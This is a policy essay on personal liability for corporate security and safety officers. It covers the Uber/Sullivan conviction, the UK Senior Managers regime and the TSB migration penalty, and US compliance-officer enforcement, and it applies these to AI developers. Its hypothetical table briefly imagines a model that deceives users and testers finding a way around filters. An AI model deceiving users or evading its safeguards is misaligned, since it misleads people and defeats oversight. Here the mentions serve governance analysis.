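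Sullivan told the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, that the hackers had signed. He did not tell Uber's general counsel, but told other employees that he had. He also approved new statements to the FTC that the company's stored data was encrypted, although the breach had just exposed unencrypted data. He and his team knew that he had "just" testified on the subject and that the news would "play very badly".

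Uber hired a new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, in the autumn of 2017. Sullivan told him about the hack but falsely said the hackers had downloaded no data. He also left out the scale of the breach and the size of the payment. Khosrowshahi learned the truth, fired Sullivan and made the breach public. The FTC then withdrew its acceptance of a settlement with Uber and drew up a new one with more reporting duties.

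### The two offences

A jury convicted Sullivan in 2022 of obstruction of justice and misprision of a felony. To prove obstruction, prosecutors had to show that a federal department or agency had a proceeding under way, that Sullivan knew about it, and that he intentionally and corruptly tried to influence or impede it. The maximum sentence for obstruction is normally five years.

Misprision is the crime of knowing about someone else's felony and concealing it. The felony here was the hack. Prosecutors had to show that the hackers had completed it, that Sullivan fully knew this, and that he knew the crime carried more than a year in prison. A plea agreement he had signed as a prosecutor in another hacking case helped prove the last point, because it noted a five-year maximum.

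Sullivan faced up to eight years in prison, according to Baker Botts' *Ninth Circuit Upholds Conviction of Former Uber Security Chief Joseph Sullivan*. He instead received three years' probation and 200 hours of community service, though the conviction left him with a criminal record.

### Sullivan's appeal

In March 2025 three judges of the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, unanimously upheld Sullivan's conviction. His argument that matters most to other executives was that Uber had a duty to inform the FTC but he personally did not. He said the jury might therefore have convicted him merely for staying silent when the law allowed it.

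The court did not decide whether a person with no personal duty to disclose can commit obstruction by staying silent. It did not need to, because a person who wilfully causes someone else to commit an offence is also guilty of it. Uber plainly had to disclose the breach, and McKeown thought the jury could not realistically have found that Sullivan withheld the information on purpose without also finding that he caused Uber to break its duty. Sullivan answered that he had told the chief executive at the time. McKeown rejected this argument in a footnote, partly because it did not cover everything he had withheld.

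A safety officer who raises a problem privately with the chief executive has probably discharged her responsibility if she then leaves the company's statements to others. Sullivan, however, went on to approve statements to the investigators himself. An executive who handles a cover-up is easier to convict than one who only hears about it. Kalanick also knew about the agreement with the hackers, but McKeown's opinion mentions criminal charges only against Sullivan and one of the hackers.

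Sullivan also argued that the non-disclosure agreement had authorised the hack after the fact, so there was no felony to conceal. McKeown replied that permission has to exist at the time of access. Otherwise, hackers could steal data, demand a ransom and insist on being declared researchers as part of the deal. A company could also retroactively cancel an honest researcher's permission the day after he used it.

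The court also rejected two more technical arguments. Sullivan argued that the trial judge should have told the jury to look for a "nexus" between his conduct and the FTC's investigation, but the court found that the ordinary instructions already implied one. He also objected to the jury seeing a hacker's guilty plea, which the court said the jury was entitled to see because it helped to prove the felony.

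In November 2025, the Ninth Circuit refused Sullivan a rehearing. He then asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that federal appeal courts disagree about which conduct is criminal, as Berg reported in *Ex-Uber Exec Takes Data Breach Conviction To High Court* (2026). The government filed its opposition on 26 May 2026, according to the Supreme Court docket, *Joseph Sullivan, Petitioner v. United States* (2026). In June, the justices declined to hear the case, according to MLex's *Former Uber security officer denied US high court review of conviction* (2026). The conviction therefore stands, although the refusal is not a ruling on the merits.

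### Why concealment is easier to judge than poor security

Prosecutors had to prove what Sullivan knew, what he told the FTC and why, and they could do that with messages and testimony. Neither offence required them to prove that he was to blame for Uber's poor security, although the company had exposed its data twice in two years through nearly the same mistake. To punish him for that, a court would have had to decide how quickly a competent security chief could have removed every key from the company's code, and with what staff.

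A rule against concealment also burdens honest officers less than a rule that punishes every breach. Skilled attackers sometimes get past good defences, so an officer cannot be sure of preventing a breach, but she can protect herself from a charge of concealment by telling the truth. McKeown ended her opinion by stressing the "importance of transparency even in failure situations", particularly during a federal investigation.

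But she can also protect herself by not finding out. Misprision requires full knowledge of the felony, and obstruction requires awareness of the proceeding. Someone who never opens the engineer's memo from the earlier example has nothing to conceal. A law that punishes only concealment would therefore need a separate duty to run the tests and read the results, and it may be hard to avoid judging that duty by a standard of reasonable steps.

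Sullivan's offences would also cover only a small part of what people fear from AI developers. If a safety officer hides the fact that a model failed a test of whether it would help with biological weapons, she has probably not concealed a felony, because the model's bad result is not a crime that someone else committed. Federal obstruction would apply only if a US agency had a proceeding under way. A state inquiry, such as Florida's into OpenAI, would fall outside this statute, though state law might cover obstructing it. When nobody is investigating, some other rule would have to make concealment illegal.

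### How the profession reacted

Security chiefs had reason to dislike the SolarWinds case because the SEC quoted Brown's own warnings against him. American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* describes industry leaders' fear that the SEC would "weaponize" honest risk assessments and discourage security chiefs from writing down weaknesses. Reynolds and colleagues write of "chilling effects throughout the industry". After the dismissal, SecureWorld's *The Sun Sets on the SolarWinds Lawsuit by the SEC* reported widespread relief.

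These accounts come from the trade press and from lawyers who advise companies in this position. They are good evidence that people were worried, but not that they changed what they did. Neither Reynolds and colleagues nor Tannenbaum and colleagues give figures on whether security teams recorded fewer problems or more security chiefs resigned after October 2023.

Polls of security chiefs would only partly fill the gap, especially when the sponsor sells security products. Such a company has an interest in alarming results and may recruit respondents from its own contacts. Security chiefs who say that prosecutions make the job less attractive may never have turned one down. A better study would compare the number and severity of problems that security teams recorded before and after the SEC charged Brown, both at companies under the SEC's jurisdiction and at similar companies outside it.

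New disclosure rules on cybersecurity would complicate even that comparison, because they took effect for public companies in December 2023, less than two months after the SEC sued Brown. Companies must report a serious incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, and describe each year how they manage cyber risk and what part their executives play. If security chiefs gained bigger budgets or more access to the board after that, the rules could be the cause as easily as the lawsuit. The same problem would arise in judging the effects of an AI law that introduced personal liability and compulsory reporting together.

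A security executive with "chief" in her title may still not count as an officer under her employer's directors and officers (D&O) insurance policy, which could leave her without cover for her legal costs. Policies also commonly exclude deliberate crimes once a court has established them. Good cover would help most in a case like Brown's, with years of legal bills and no finding of wrongdoing. An AI developer that appoints a safety officer could settle insurance and indemnity in her contract before anything goes wrong.

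The lawyers' advice gives some idea of how companies might respond. Reynolds and colleagues tell security chiefs to vet any public statement that carries their name, and to keep security policies up to date, followed and documented. Tannenbaum and colleagues want companies to tie public statements to verified technical facts and to record how they judged the seriousness of an incident. None of this requires anyone to stop writing honest warnings, but a law firm that thought its clients should write fewer warnings would be unlikely to publish that advice.

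Some of the extra paperwork would be defensive and some would be useful. The SEC alleged that Brown had at times not raised problems far enough within the company, and a record showing that he had raised them would have been a good answer. The messages at Uber discussed how the news would look to the FTC. Sullivan's prosecution gives staff a reason to avoid writing messages like that, which does little harm to safety. The SolarWinds complaint, however, gave them a reason to avoid writing that a system was vulnerable, which a security team must be able to say to do its job.

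### Which statements in an AI safety framework could prove false?

A safety framework resembles the SolarWinds Security Statement in that the company publishes it on its website, it describes internal practice that outsiders cannot see, and investors as well as customers may rely on it. US rules against securities fraud also cover private sales of shares, so an unlisted developer can also be exposed. The comparison is especially close for Anthropic, which has filed for a stock market listing.

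The table applies Engelmayer's distinctions to invented examples of statements that a framework or risk report might contain. The last column is an inference from one judge's ruling.

| Public statement | Internal record that could contradict it | Likely exposure |
|---|---|---|
| We test every new model for biological-weapons help before release | A log showing that the team skipped half the tests | High, because this is a specific claim about practice |
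| This model did not reach our danger threshold | An earlier test run in which it did | High if the officer knew of the run, lower if experts disagreed about what it meant |
| Our filters block requests for help with cyberattacks | A report by the company's own testers on a simple way around them | High if the claim is absolute, lower if it admits failures |
| Future models might deceive their users | Results showing that the current model already does | Uncertain, since a similar claim against SolarWinds failed |
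| Our safety team has the resources it needs | A memo saying that the team cannot keep up | Moderate, because "needs" is partly a matter of opinion |
| Safety is at the heart of everything we do | Almost any complaint from the safety team | Very low, because this is puffery |

Threshold claims are the hardest to assess because test results depend on how hard the testers try. If they leave out basic techniques, as Anthropic's did in some early tests, a report that a model scored below the threshold could be accurate but still misleading about what the model can do. If the safety officer had a memo explaining this and signed the report without mentioning it, a court would have a fairly clear question to answer. If the techniques were invented a month after she signed, blaming her would rely on the kind of hindsight that Engelmayer rejected.

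Minor lapses should matter less. Anthropic disclosed that one round of tests finished three days late, but that does not make it false to say that the company tests its models regularly, just as stray access rights did not prove that SolarWinds had no access controls. A prosecutor would need evidence that the lapses were common or serious enough to make the public description inaccurate.

Statements can also become false after publication. SolarWinds had its Security Statement online before and after its stock market debut, and part of the case against Sullivan was that he did not correct what Uber had told the FTC. A developer may leave a framework on its website while it trains several new models, and what the framework says about safeguards may no longer be true by the third model. Somebody has to be responsible for checking, and the safety officer is the natural choice because she sees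 the test results first.

The puffery ruling protected SolarWinds's vague boasts but not its precise claims about passwords, which gives AI developers an incentive to be vague. To protect its officers, a developer could replace "we test every model for these five dangers" with "we take a rigorous approach to testing", and the public would learn less. Liability for false statements can only improve disclosure if companies must also make specific statements. The SEC's 2023 rules require some specific disclosures about cybersecurity. For AI, California has a rule on false safety statements by developers, and a law could go further by making a named person certify particular facts, as executives already do for company accounts.

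Such a law would also have to settle how courts treat the engineer's memo. Treating a warning as proof that the public statement was false would encourage employees to write records defensively. A court could instead compare the statement with what the company did, and use the memo to establish when the officer knew of a problem and whom she told. An officer who passed the memo to the board and corrected the published report would then want it kept on record.

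## The UK Senior Managers Regime in banking

In the SolarWinds and Uber cases, the authorities had to establish after the event what each security chief had been responsible for. Under the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began in March 2016, banks must tell their regulators in advance which executive is responsible for each part of the business. The regulators can fine or ban an executive who fails to take reasonable steps to keep their part within the rules.

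Two regulators run the regime, and both supervise large banks. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the safety and soundness of banks, insurers and major investment firms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets.

### Why Parliament wanted names

British taxpayers rescued several banks in the 2008 crisis, but very few of the people who had run them faced any sanction. The regulator at the time already approved individuals for senior posts. To punish one, it had to show that the person was at fault, which was difficult because banks made their biggest decisions in committees where every executive shared responsibility. At HBOS, one of the largest failures, the regulator punished only one member of top management, the head of corporate lending, Peter Cummings, whom it fined and banned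 in 2012.

In 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards complained of an "accountability firewall" between senior bankers and the misconduct below them. Executives could plead ignorance, which gave them a reason not to find out. Sullivan's offences at Uber raise the same problem. The commission wanted banks to assign each important responsibility to one person, who could not then claim ignorance.

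Parliament put most of this into law later that year. It also created a crime for senior managers whose decisions cause a bank to fail, with a maximum sentence of seven years in prison. A prosecutor must show that the manager knew of the risk and that her conduct fell far below what anyone could reasonably expect of someone in her role. Because the offence applies only when a bank fails, prosecutors have had little occasion to use it, and the regulators' powers to fine and ban managers matter much more in practice.

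### How a bank allocates responsibility

A bank must get a regulator's approval before it appoints anyone to a senior management function. These posts include the chief executive, the chair, the heads of finance and risk, and the people who run the main businesses. A catch-all post covers the most senior person in charge of an area who holds no other listed function, so a chief information officer can come under the regime. The bank first checks that the candidate is "fit and proper", and the regulator then makes its own assessment. The PRA cut its median time for deciding these cases from 62 days to 28 in a year, according to *PS12/26* (2026), which sets out its latest rule changes.

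Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what she answers for. The bank also keeps a responsibilities map, a single document showing how these duties fit together across the firm and who reports to whom. If two managers each believe the other is watching a supplier, the map should show the gap.

Regulators partly determine what goes into these documents. Their rulebooks list "prescribed responsibilities", such as making sure the bank follows the rules on outsourcing. The bank can choose who takes each one, but it must assign them all, including the unwelcome ones.

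Conduct rules require most employees to act with integrity and with due skill and care, and to be open with the regulators. Senior managers must also control their part of the business effectively, take reasonable steps to keep it within the rules, delegate only to suitable people and supervise them, and disclose anything the regulators would reasonably expect to hear about. This disclosure rule covers much more than the offences in the Uber case, because it applies even when nobody is investigating and no crime has taken place.

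The "certification" in the regime's name covers people below this level who could still do significant harm in their jobs, such as traders and some advisers. Their employer, not the regulator, checks every year that they are fit for the work and gives them a certificate.

### What the regulator has to prove

The duty of responsibility connects a bank's breach to an individual. To penalise a senior manager under it, the regulator must prove four things:

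1. She was a senior manager at the time.
2. The bank broke a regulatory requirement.
3. She was responsible for managing the activity in which the breach occurred.
4. She did not take the steps that a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it continuing.

The statement and the map provide much of the proof for the third point, and most of the argument is about the fourth. PS12/26 notes that the PRA's guidance lists factors for its staff to consider, including how long the manager had been in the role and how much time she had to act. A manager who inherited a failing system a week earlier is less at fault than one who ran it for three years.

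Under the 2013 law, a senior manager would have been liable if her bank broke a rule in her area, unless she could satisfy the regulator that she had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. In October 2015, five months before the regime took effect, the government dropped this reversal of the burden of proof. It was planning to extend the regime from banks to tens of thousands of other financial firms, many of them small, and considered the reversal disproportionate for those firms. Some lawyers had also questioned whether the reversal was compatible with the right to a fair hearing. Critics saw the change as a concession to the banks, but Andrew Bailey, who then ran the PRA, argued that it affected process and not substance.

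Bailey was right about most cases, because a manager under investigation has to explain what she did to satisfy the regulator, whoever carries the burden of proof. But the burden decides the outcome when the evidence is thin or evenly balanced. If nobody recorded a conversation in which she demanded more tests, she would have lost under the original law and might well win under the present one. A reversed burden therefore gives managers a stronger reason to document everything. Some of those records would be useful, but it also makes extensive records a manager's best defence, which leads to defensive documentation.

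### Carlos Abarca and the TSB migration

TSB, a retail bank with about 5.2 million customers, separated from Lloyds in 2014 but kept using Lloyds's computer systems. The Spanish bank Sabadell bid for TSB in 2015, partly to save money by moving it to Sabadell's own technology. In October 2015, TSB hired Carlos Abarca from Sabadell as chief information officer. At Sabadell he had also been chief executive of the Spanish arm of SABIS, the group's technology subsidiary. At TSB he had to supervise SABIS, which was going to build and run the new platform, according to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023), its published decision on his case.

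TSB's documents defined his role clearly. His statement of responsibilities made him responsible for designing and managing the migration, and the map made him accountable for building and carrying out the programme. TSB's register of major risks listed him as the owner of the risk that the migration would make the bank's services unstable. He shared the prescribed responsibility for outsourcing with another senior manager, but the written division assigned him the relationship with SABIS.

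He had plenty of warnings. TSB missed its first target of November 2017, and Abarca was instrumental in postponing the move. The bank transferred a few services early, including its mobile app and cash machines, and each had problems. In October 2017 he and other executives reported that some of the incidents came from defects that testing had missed. The board heard in the same month that TSB still did not understand the full risk in SABIS's services, which depended on 85 subcontractors that had no direct contracts with TSB. In January 2018 the bank's risk team warned that migrating in April would depart from three of the principles TSB had adopted to keep the move safe.

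#### The letter he relied on

TSB wanted assurance from SABIS that the platform would perform as agreed. On 4 April 2018, SABIS asked its four most critical subcontractors for confirmation. It wrote to Abarca the next day that three had said they were ready and that it expected no trouble with the fourth. Some tests would take about another week, but SABIS felt "comfortable" that they would raise no concerns. The last confirmation arrived on 10 April, the day TSB's board met to decide whether to give up its fallback of running on a copy of Lloyds's system. All but one of the subcontractors had attached caveats about unfinished work.

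Abarca then had to give the board a written attestation, dated 17 April. In the only paragraph about SABIS, he repeated its assurance that by the time of the move it would have done what it had promised, and added, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." TSB stored the letter in an electronic data room but did not include it in the board's papers.

The migration took place over the weekend of 20 to 22 April. The data moved successfully, but branch systems failed and customers could not reliably use online, mobile or telephone banking. The disruption affected all 550 branches and 1.9 million customers, and TSB did not resolve it until December. The bank could not realistically return to Lloyds's platform. TSB paid customers £32.7 million in redress, according to the Bank of England.

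#### What he should have asked

The PRA faulted Abarca for accepting SABIS's expectations as if they were facts, though it did not expect him to test the platform himself. In its view, he should have found out whether SABIS had finished its tests, and asked for an updated letter before he signed. He should also have checked whether SABIS had examined its subcontractors' assurances critically or merely collected them, and made sure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after the trouble with the early services, because a supplier that had struggled with cash machines might not be ready to run the systems for the whole bank.

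He could have asked these questions in a short email, which makes the case against him look strong. But the PRA did not have to prove that any one of them would have exposed the direct causes of the failure, which were faults in configuration, capacity and coding. It concluded that his failings contributed significantly to the disruption and that his conduct "fell outside the range of reasonable responses for a CIO in his position". That wording allows competent people to make different choices. The PRA did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless.

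The PRA fined Abarca for breaking the conduct rule on reasonable steps rather than the duty of responsibility, although the test is almost the same. It started with £116,600, which was 15% of his £777,357 income in the tax year before the migration, and took off 30% because he settled. The final fine of £81,620 was about five and a half weeks' pay. The regulators' rules forbid a firm to pay such a fine for a current or former employee, so he presumably paid it himself. The two regulators fined TSB a total of £48.65 million, roughly 600 times as much.

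Abarca's fine was 0.25% of what TSB paid to customers alone. Polinsky and Shavell's model suggests that a small fine can still work under a reasonable-steps standard, because a manager can avoid it by asking the right questions. The fine may also have been the smaller part of Abarca's punishment, because future employers can read a 30-page account of his mistakes on the regulator's website.

Abarca failed despite extensive paperwork. TSB's memo recommending the move ran to 972 pages, and external consultants wrote more than 40 reports on the programme. Executives answered a grid of assurance questions and stored their evidence, then signed attestations that were identical except for Abarca's extra paragraph on SABIS. Yet the board never received the letter on which its most important assurance depended. A regulator that looked mainly at the volume of documentation would have rated TSB highly.

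An AI safety officer could easily make the same mistake. Suppose a testing team writes in a memo that a model's safeguards "will be ready" by launch, though some attempts to break them are unfinished, and the officer tells the board she is satisfied. By the PRA's reasoning, she should find out what tests the team has completed and what it found, and attach the team's own words to her report to the board. She would also have to go back to the team if the results changed between the memo and the launch.

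### How often managers are punished

The regulators have opened dozens of investigations into senior managers under the regime since 2016, but only a handful have ended in a fine or a ban. The best-known target is Jes Staley, a former chief executive of Barclays. In 2018 the two regulators fined him about £642,000 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. The FCA later decided to ban him and fine him £1.8 million for approving a misleading letter from Barclays about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. A tribunal upheld the ban in 2025 but reduced the fine to about £1.1 million.

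Staley's cases concerned his own acts, and the Barclays letter resembles the statements that Sullivan approved at Uber. Abarca's case is more unusual because it concerned the ordinary management of a difficult project. The PRA published its decision almost five years after the migration and more than three years after he left his post at TSB.

The small number of penalties may mean that managers have become more careful, leaving the regulators with less to punish, or that the regulators find it too hard to prove that a manager's steps were unreasonable. The totals fit either explanation, but they do show that a regime can threaten managers with personal liability for a decade and penalize few of them. That might reassure some opponents of such rules for AI developers and disappoint some supporters.

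### Has behaviour improved?

The regulators think the regime has helped. In a 2020 evaluation, the PRA reported that about 95% of the firms it surveyed saw a positive effect on individual behaviour. A year earlier, the FCA had found from interviews at banks that senior managers were clearer about what they were accountable for, but many firms struggled to explain how they would measure a change in culture. In its 2026 statement, the PRA says the regime is "widely regarded" as having made firms and the financial system safer.

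None of this is strong evidence about how bankers behave. The PRA was evaluating its own regime by asking firms it supervises, and a bank has little to gain by telling its supervisor that nothing has changed. The firms' answers are better evidence that managers know what they are responsible for, since managers can report this directly.

The regime's staggered start would allow a better test. It applied to banks from March 2016, insurers from December 2018 and most other financial firms from December 2019, so a researcher could compare risk-taking, hiring and resignations at firms already under the regime with those at firms not yet covered. Other events would still make that comparison difficult. The vote to leave the European Union came three months after the first start date, and the pandemic came three months after the last. Large banks were also separating their retail business from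 their riskier activities then. And because Parliament had passed the law in 2013, some managers would have changed their habits, or left, well before it took effect.

### The complaint about paperwork

The most detailed criticism comes from firms. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) summarises 58 responses to the government's plans for change. Firms with many certified staff said they carried out thousands of annual assessments, which took up managers' and compliance departments' time for no clear purpose. Several regarded the certificate as a formality. Others complained about having to update statements of responsibilities whenever someone covered for a colleague or a reporting line changed.

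Most of these complaints could be true even if behaviour improved, as the regulators claim. The annual certification checks on staff below senior management create the most paperwork, while the supposed benefit comes mainly from telling a few powerful people what they are responsible for. A minority of respondents defended certification, arguing that it gives more junior staff a sense of responsibility. But a rule limited to a few executives would avoid much of the burden that firms describe.

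The exception is recruitment, where several firms objected to personal accountability itself, telling the Treasury that it deters international candidates for senior posts, especially Americans. This is only weak evidence that liability drives good people away, because the firms were lobbying for lighter rules and gave no count of the candidates they had lost. They also blamed slow approvals and British rules that make bankers wait years for part of their pay. An American banker can avoid all of this by staying in New York, and an AI researcher could similarly avoid personal liability by working elsewhere if only one country imposed it.

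### The reforms of 2026

The government and the regulators want to halve the regime's burden while keeping individual accountability. They are doing this in two phases, because the regulators could change some rules themselves but needed Parliament to change others.

Most of the first set of changes took effect on 24 April 2026. When a senior manager leaves unexpectedly, a firm now has twelve weeks to apply for approval of a successor, whereas previously it had to obtain approval within that time. Firms also have longer to report changes to managers' responsibilities. They no longer need to certify people for several overlapping functions, which the FCA (2026) expects to cut the number of certified roles by about 15%. The PRA tightened the rules in one respect, by requiring anyone temporarily filling a senior post to meet the senior managers' conduct rules, even without approval.

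In the second phase, HM Treasury intends to remove from the statute the certification scheme, the detailed provisions on statements of responsibilities, and the requirement to report every disciplinary case under the conduct rules. The regulators could replace these with lighter rules of their own. For some senior posts, a firm would only have to do its own checks and then notify the regulator of the appointment.

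In October the regulators proposed to end certification for about 139,000 people. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reports an FCA estimate that the proposals could save firms £229.9 million a year. That is about £1,650 for each person. The number of posts facing enhanced checks would also fall significantly, according to the Bank of England's *Regulators unveil plans to simplify Senior Manager and Certification Regime* (2026). Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* reports that some lawyers object to the lighter checks and warn that they could let in "bad apples".

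The necessary legislation, the Financial Services and Markets Bill, passed from the House of Lords to the House of Commons in September and was still there in late November, according to the UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026). In July, Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) had reported that the bill was expected to become law by the end of the year.

After ten years of complaints, the government has cut the regime's forms and annual checks to help the industry grow, but it has kept personal liability for senior managers. Managers whom a firm appoints by notification will have the same obligations as those the regulator approves. The regulators keep their power to make conduct rules and can insist on approving a particular firm's appointments in advance. Australia introduced a similar regime for banks in 2018 and has since replaced it with a broader version,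 and Ireland's began to apply to senior executives in 2024.

### Who answers when a bank uses AI

The regime has no separate post for AI. A senior manager answers for an AI tool in her area much as she answers for her staff and suppliers, so several managers can be responsible for one tool. If a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan, the head of lending, the head of technology and the chief risk officer may all have duties. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard doubts that a manager could escape responsibility by pointing to colleagues in charge of technology or risk. It considers uncertainty about what counts as reasonable steps to be the central problem.

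MPs on the Treasury Committee had the same concern. Their report, *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (January 2026), accused the authorities of a "wait-and-see" approach that exposed the public to serious harm. The MPs asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and what is expected of senior managers under the regime when AI causes harm. They also wanted the Treasury to designate the main AI and cloud suppliers as "critical third parties", which would bring the services they sell to banks under the regulators' oversight.

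In their April replies, all three authorities rejected the "wait-and-see" label and said existing rules already covered AI (Wiles, 2026, *Regulators reject AI "wait and see" criticism*). The FCA said it had "steered away from traditional methods of rules and guidance" because the technology was changing so fast, but agreed to share examples of good practice (Computer Weekly, *Finance regulators to address AI risks*). The Treasury expected to make its first decisions on critical suppliers during 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026, *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*).

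A review of AI in retail finance for the FCA then left the regime for senior managers unchanged, although the law firm A&O Shearman, in *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), expected some clarification for AI that acts autonomously. In October the FCA published the promised examples in *AI in financial services* (2026). David Rundle, a lawyer at BCLP, complained that they did little to clarify what the regulator expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FCA has since reminded firms using AI agents that responsibility stays with the business and its senior managers.

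The FCA has a reasonable case against detailed rules, since a checklist written for the models of early 2026 would already be out of date. But a manager can hardly plan her work around a standard she will discover only when someone investigates her. Examples help much more if they show what a competent manager did with incomplete information than if they only recommend "strong governance".

The regime also leaves an odd gap when a bank builds a service on a frontier developer's model. Abarca's case suggests that the bank's manager cannot simply accept the developer's word that the model is safe, and has to ask about unfinished tests and known weaknesses. But nobody at the developer has to be personally accountable to a British financial regulator for the answers. Designating the developer as a critical third party would give the regulators some power over the company, but would not make its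 safety officer a senior manager under the regime.

### Which parts would suit AI developers

The statements of responsibilities and the responsibilities map would transfer most easily to AI developers. The handful of frontier developers could each write these documents in a few weeks. OpenAI would have to settle which duties belong to its head of preparedness and which to its head of safety systems. Anthropic would have to write down what happens when its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer disagree about a release. A government could publish the maps or have companies file them in confidence. Either way, investigators would have a better starting point than old meeting minutes.

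A law would also need a list of prescribed responsibilities, or developers might leave out those they found awkward. Obvious candidates include testing for dangerous capabilities, protecting model weights, reporting serious incidents and checking that public safety reports are accurate. Many of these would go to the people who run research and products, as under the EU's Code of Practice, because the British approach names whoever controls an activity.

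The rules on vacancies would help with gaps like the one in OpenAI's preparedness post in 2025. A developer would have twelve weeks to propose a replacement, and whoever filled in would have to follow the conduct rules. Banks must also make sure that a new senior manager receives the information she needs from her predecessor. The same requirement at AI developers would reduce the risk that a warning is lost when its recipient changes jobs.

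Other parts of the regime depend on a regulator with expert staff. The regulator has to judge whether a candidate is competent before approving her, and in AI many of the people qualified to judge work for the developers or used to. A duty to disclose works only if an official can understand a worrying test result and act on it. Otherwise, the company could claim to have informed the government even if nobody had read the safety officer's report.

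The reasonable-steps standard would be harder to apply to AI developers than to banks. The PRA supervises many banks and had published its expectations on outsourcing before TSB's migration, so it could compare Abarca with other chief information officers. With only a handful of AI developers, normal practice is whatever those companies do, and if they all skip a test, skipping it may look reasonable. A regulator could correct for this by publishing its own expectations and revising them often. A court that first considered what steps were reasonable after a disaster would have to rely on expert witnesses, many with ties to the defendant or its rivals.

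The British formula for fines would also need to change. It starts from what the manager earned from the job, which suits a banker on a large salary but not a founder whose wealth is mostly in shares. A fine of 15 percent of a modest salary would be trivial to such a founder. A ban from running a frontier developer would be a more serious threat to her, and it requires a regulator able to decide when she is fit to return.

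Speed may be the biggest difference. TSB's systems failed in 2018, and the PRA fined Abarca in 2023. In that time, a frontier developer could release several generations of models, and its safety officer might change companies twice. Supervisors who talk to a bank's managers every month can raise a concern about a migration before it happens, without proving that anyone broke a rule. A penalty five years later can only influence the next manager, who may be responsible for a very different kind of system.

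## Compliance officers at US financial firms

The UK regime makes the executives who run a bank's businesses personally liable. US regulators also pursue chief compliance officers, who don't run any of their firms' businesses. A chief compliance officer writes the firm's internal rules, checks whether staff follow them and warns management when they don't. A security chief's daily work may be closer to an AI safety officer's, but the compliance officer's legal position is a better match, because the law requires firms to appoint one and often gives that officer no power to stop the people they advise.

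### The duty to appoint one

Three sets of rules create the post:

- Investment advisers, which manage other people's money, must have written policies "reasonably designed" to prevent breaches of the law. An SEC rule requires them to name the person who administers those policies.
- Brokers must designate a chief compliance officer under the rules of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates them under the SEC's supervision and that some people want to copy for AI.
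- Banks, brokers and money-transfer companies must run a programme against money laundering under the Bank Secrecy Act and put a compliance officer in charge of it. They must also report suspicious transactions to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, known as FinCEN.

The rules contain much less about what the officer can do. The New York City Bar Association's *Framework for Chief Compliance Officer Liability in the Financial Sector* (2021) criticizes the lack of any rule guaranteeing the officer a minimum of staff or money. She also has no protection against retaliation beyond the ordinary whistleblower laws. The association's earlier *Report on Chief Compliance Officer Liability in the Financial Sector* (2020) cites a 2016 PwC survey in which only 35% of respondents said their compliance chief helped to develop or carry out corporate strategy.

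### When the SEC charges compliance officers

In 2015 Andrew Ceresney, then the SEC's enforcement director, named three situations in which the agency charges compliance officers. One of his successors, Gurbir Grewal, repeated them in October 2023 with recent examples, which Bressler's *SEC Enforcement Chief Issues Reminder Concerning Compliance Officer Liability* (2023) describes:

- **Taking part in misconduct.** The SEC accused the compliance chief of a payments company of trading on inside information that he found by secretly using his girlfriend's laptop.
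- **Misleading the regulator.** One officer backdated and falsified records that she gave the SEC during an insider-trading inquiry.
- **Wholesale failure to do the job.** At a small investment adviser, the man responsible for compliance did not update the training handbook, hold training or carry out annual reviews. Grewal summed up such cases as "no education, no engagement and no execution".

The City Bar says compliance officers do not ask for protection from charges of taking part in misconduct or deceiving regulators. The charges against Sullivan at Uber were similar.

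Carelessness can look like deception, though. David Osunkwo, an outside consultant who served as compliance chief for two investment firms, filed a form that overstated their assets by nearly $120 million. He had relied on the chief investment officer's estimate, and he wrote that this officer had certified the contents without checking with him. The SEC fined Osunkwo $30,000 and suspended him. The City Bar objects that company law in many states lets one officer rely on another's figures. That is a fair defence of using the estimate, but not of claiming that the chief investment officer had certified it. Abarca made a similar mistake with his supplier's assurance at TSB.

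### The dispute over "wholesale failure"

Most of the argument is about officers who neither joined in misconduct nor lied about it. A wholesale failure sounds like a gross failure in the role, on the scale of fault used so far. But in 2018 the SEC held that an officer is also liable if she "fails meaningfully to implement" the compliance programme for which she is directly responsible. This softer wording is closer to a failure to take reasonable steps.

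It used those words about Thaddeus North, the compliance chief of a brokerage, when it upheld a $10,000 fine and a 30-day suspension that FINRA had imposed. North's firm had an inadequate procedure for reviewing staff emails. He had tried to amend it, but his version still contained the template's instruction to "ENTER PERCENTAGE OR OTHER DEFINABLE SAMPLE SIZE". A federal appeal court upheld the decision in 2020. The City Bar argues that reviewing emails is not central enough to a compliance programme to justify charging an individual.

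The SEC's 2015 case against the compliance chief of BlackRock's advisory business is harder to defend than the case against North, who had clearly done the job badly. One of the firm's portfolio managers ran a fund with large holdings tied to his own family's business. The compliance chief knew this, oversaw a legal review and took advice from outside lawyers. The review concluded there was no conflict of interest. The SEC disagreed and found that the compliance chief had "caused" the firm's violation, without explaining why he was at fault. An officer who investigates a problem and reaches the wrong answer has not failed wholesale, though the City Bar concedes that the compliance chief's conduct could look egregious in hindsight.

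Two SEC orders from June 2015 show how heavily a compliance officer's liability can depend on his circumstances. The SEC charged the compliance chief at SFX, an advisory firm whose clients' money had been stolen, partly because he had skipped an annual review that would have exposed the theft. Eight days later it penalised another advisory firm, Pekin Singer Strauss, which had missed its annual reviews for two years, but took no action against the compliance chief. His firm had told him to spend only 10% to 20% of his time on compliance and had given him almost no staff.

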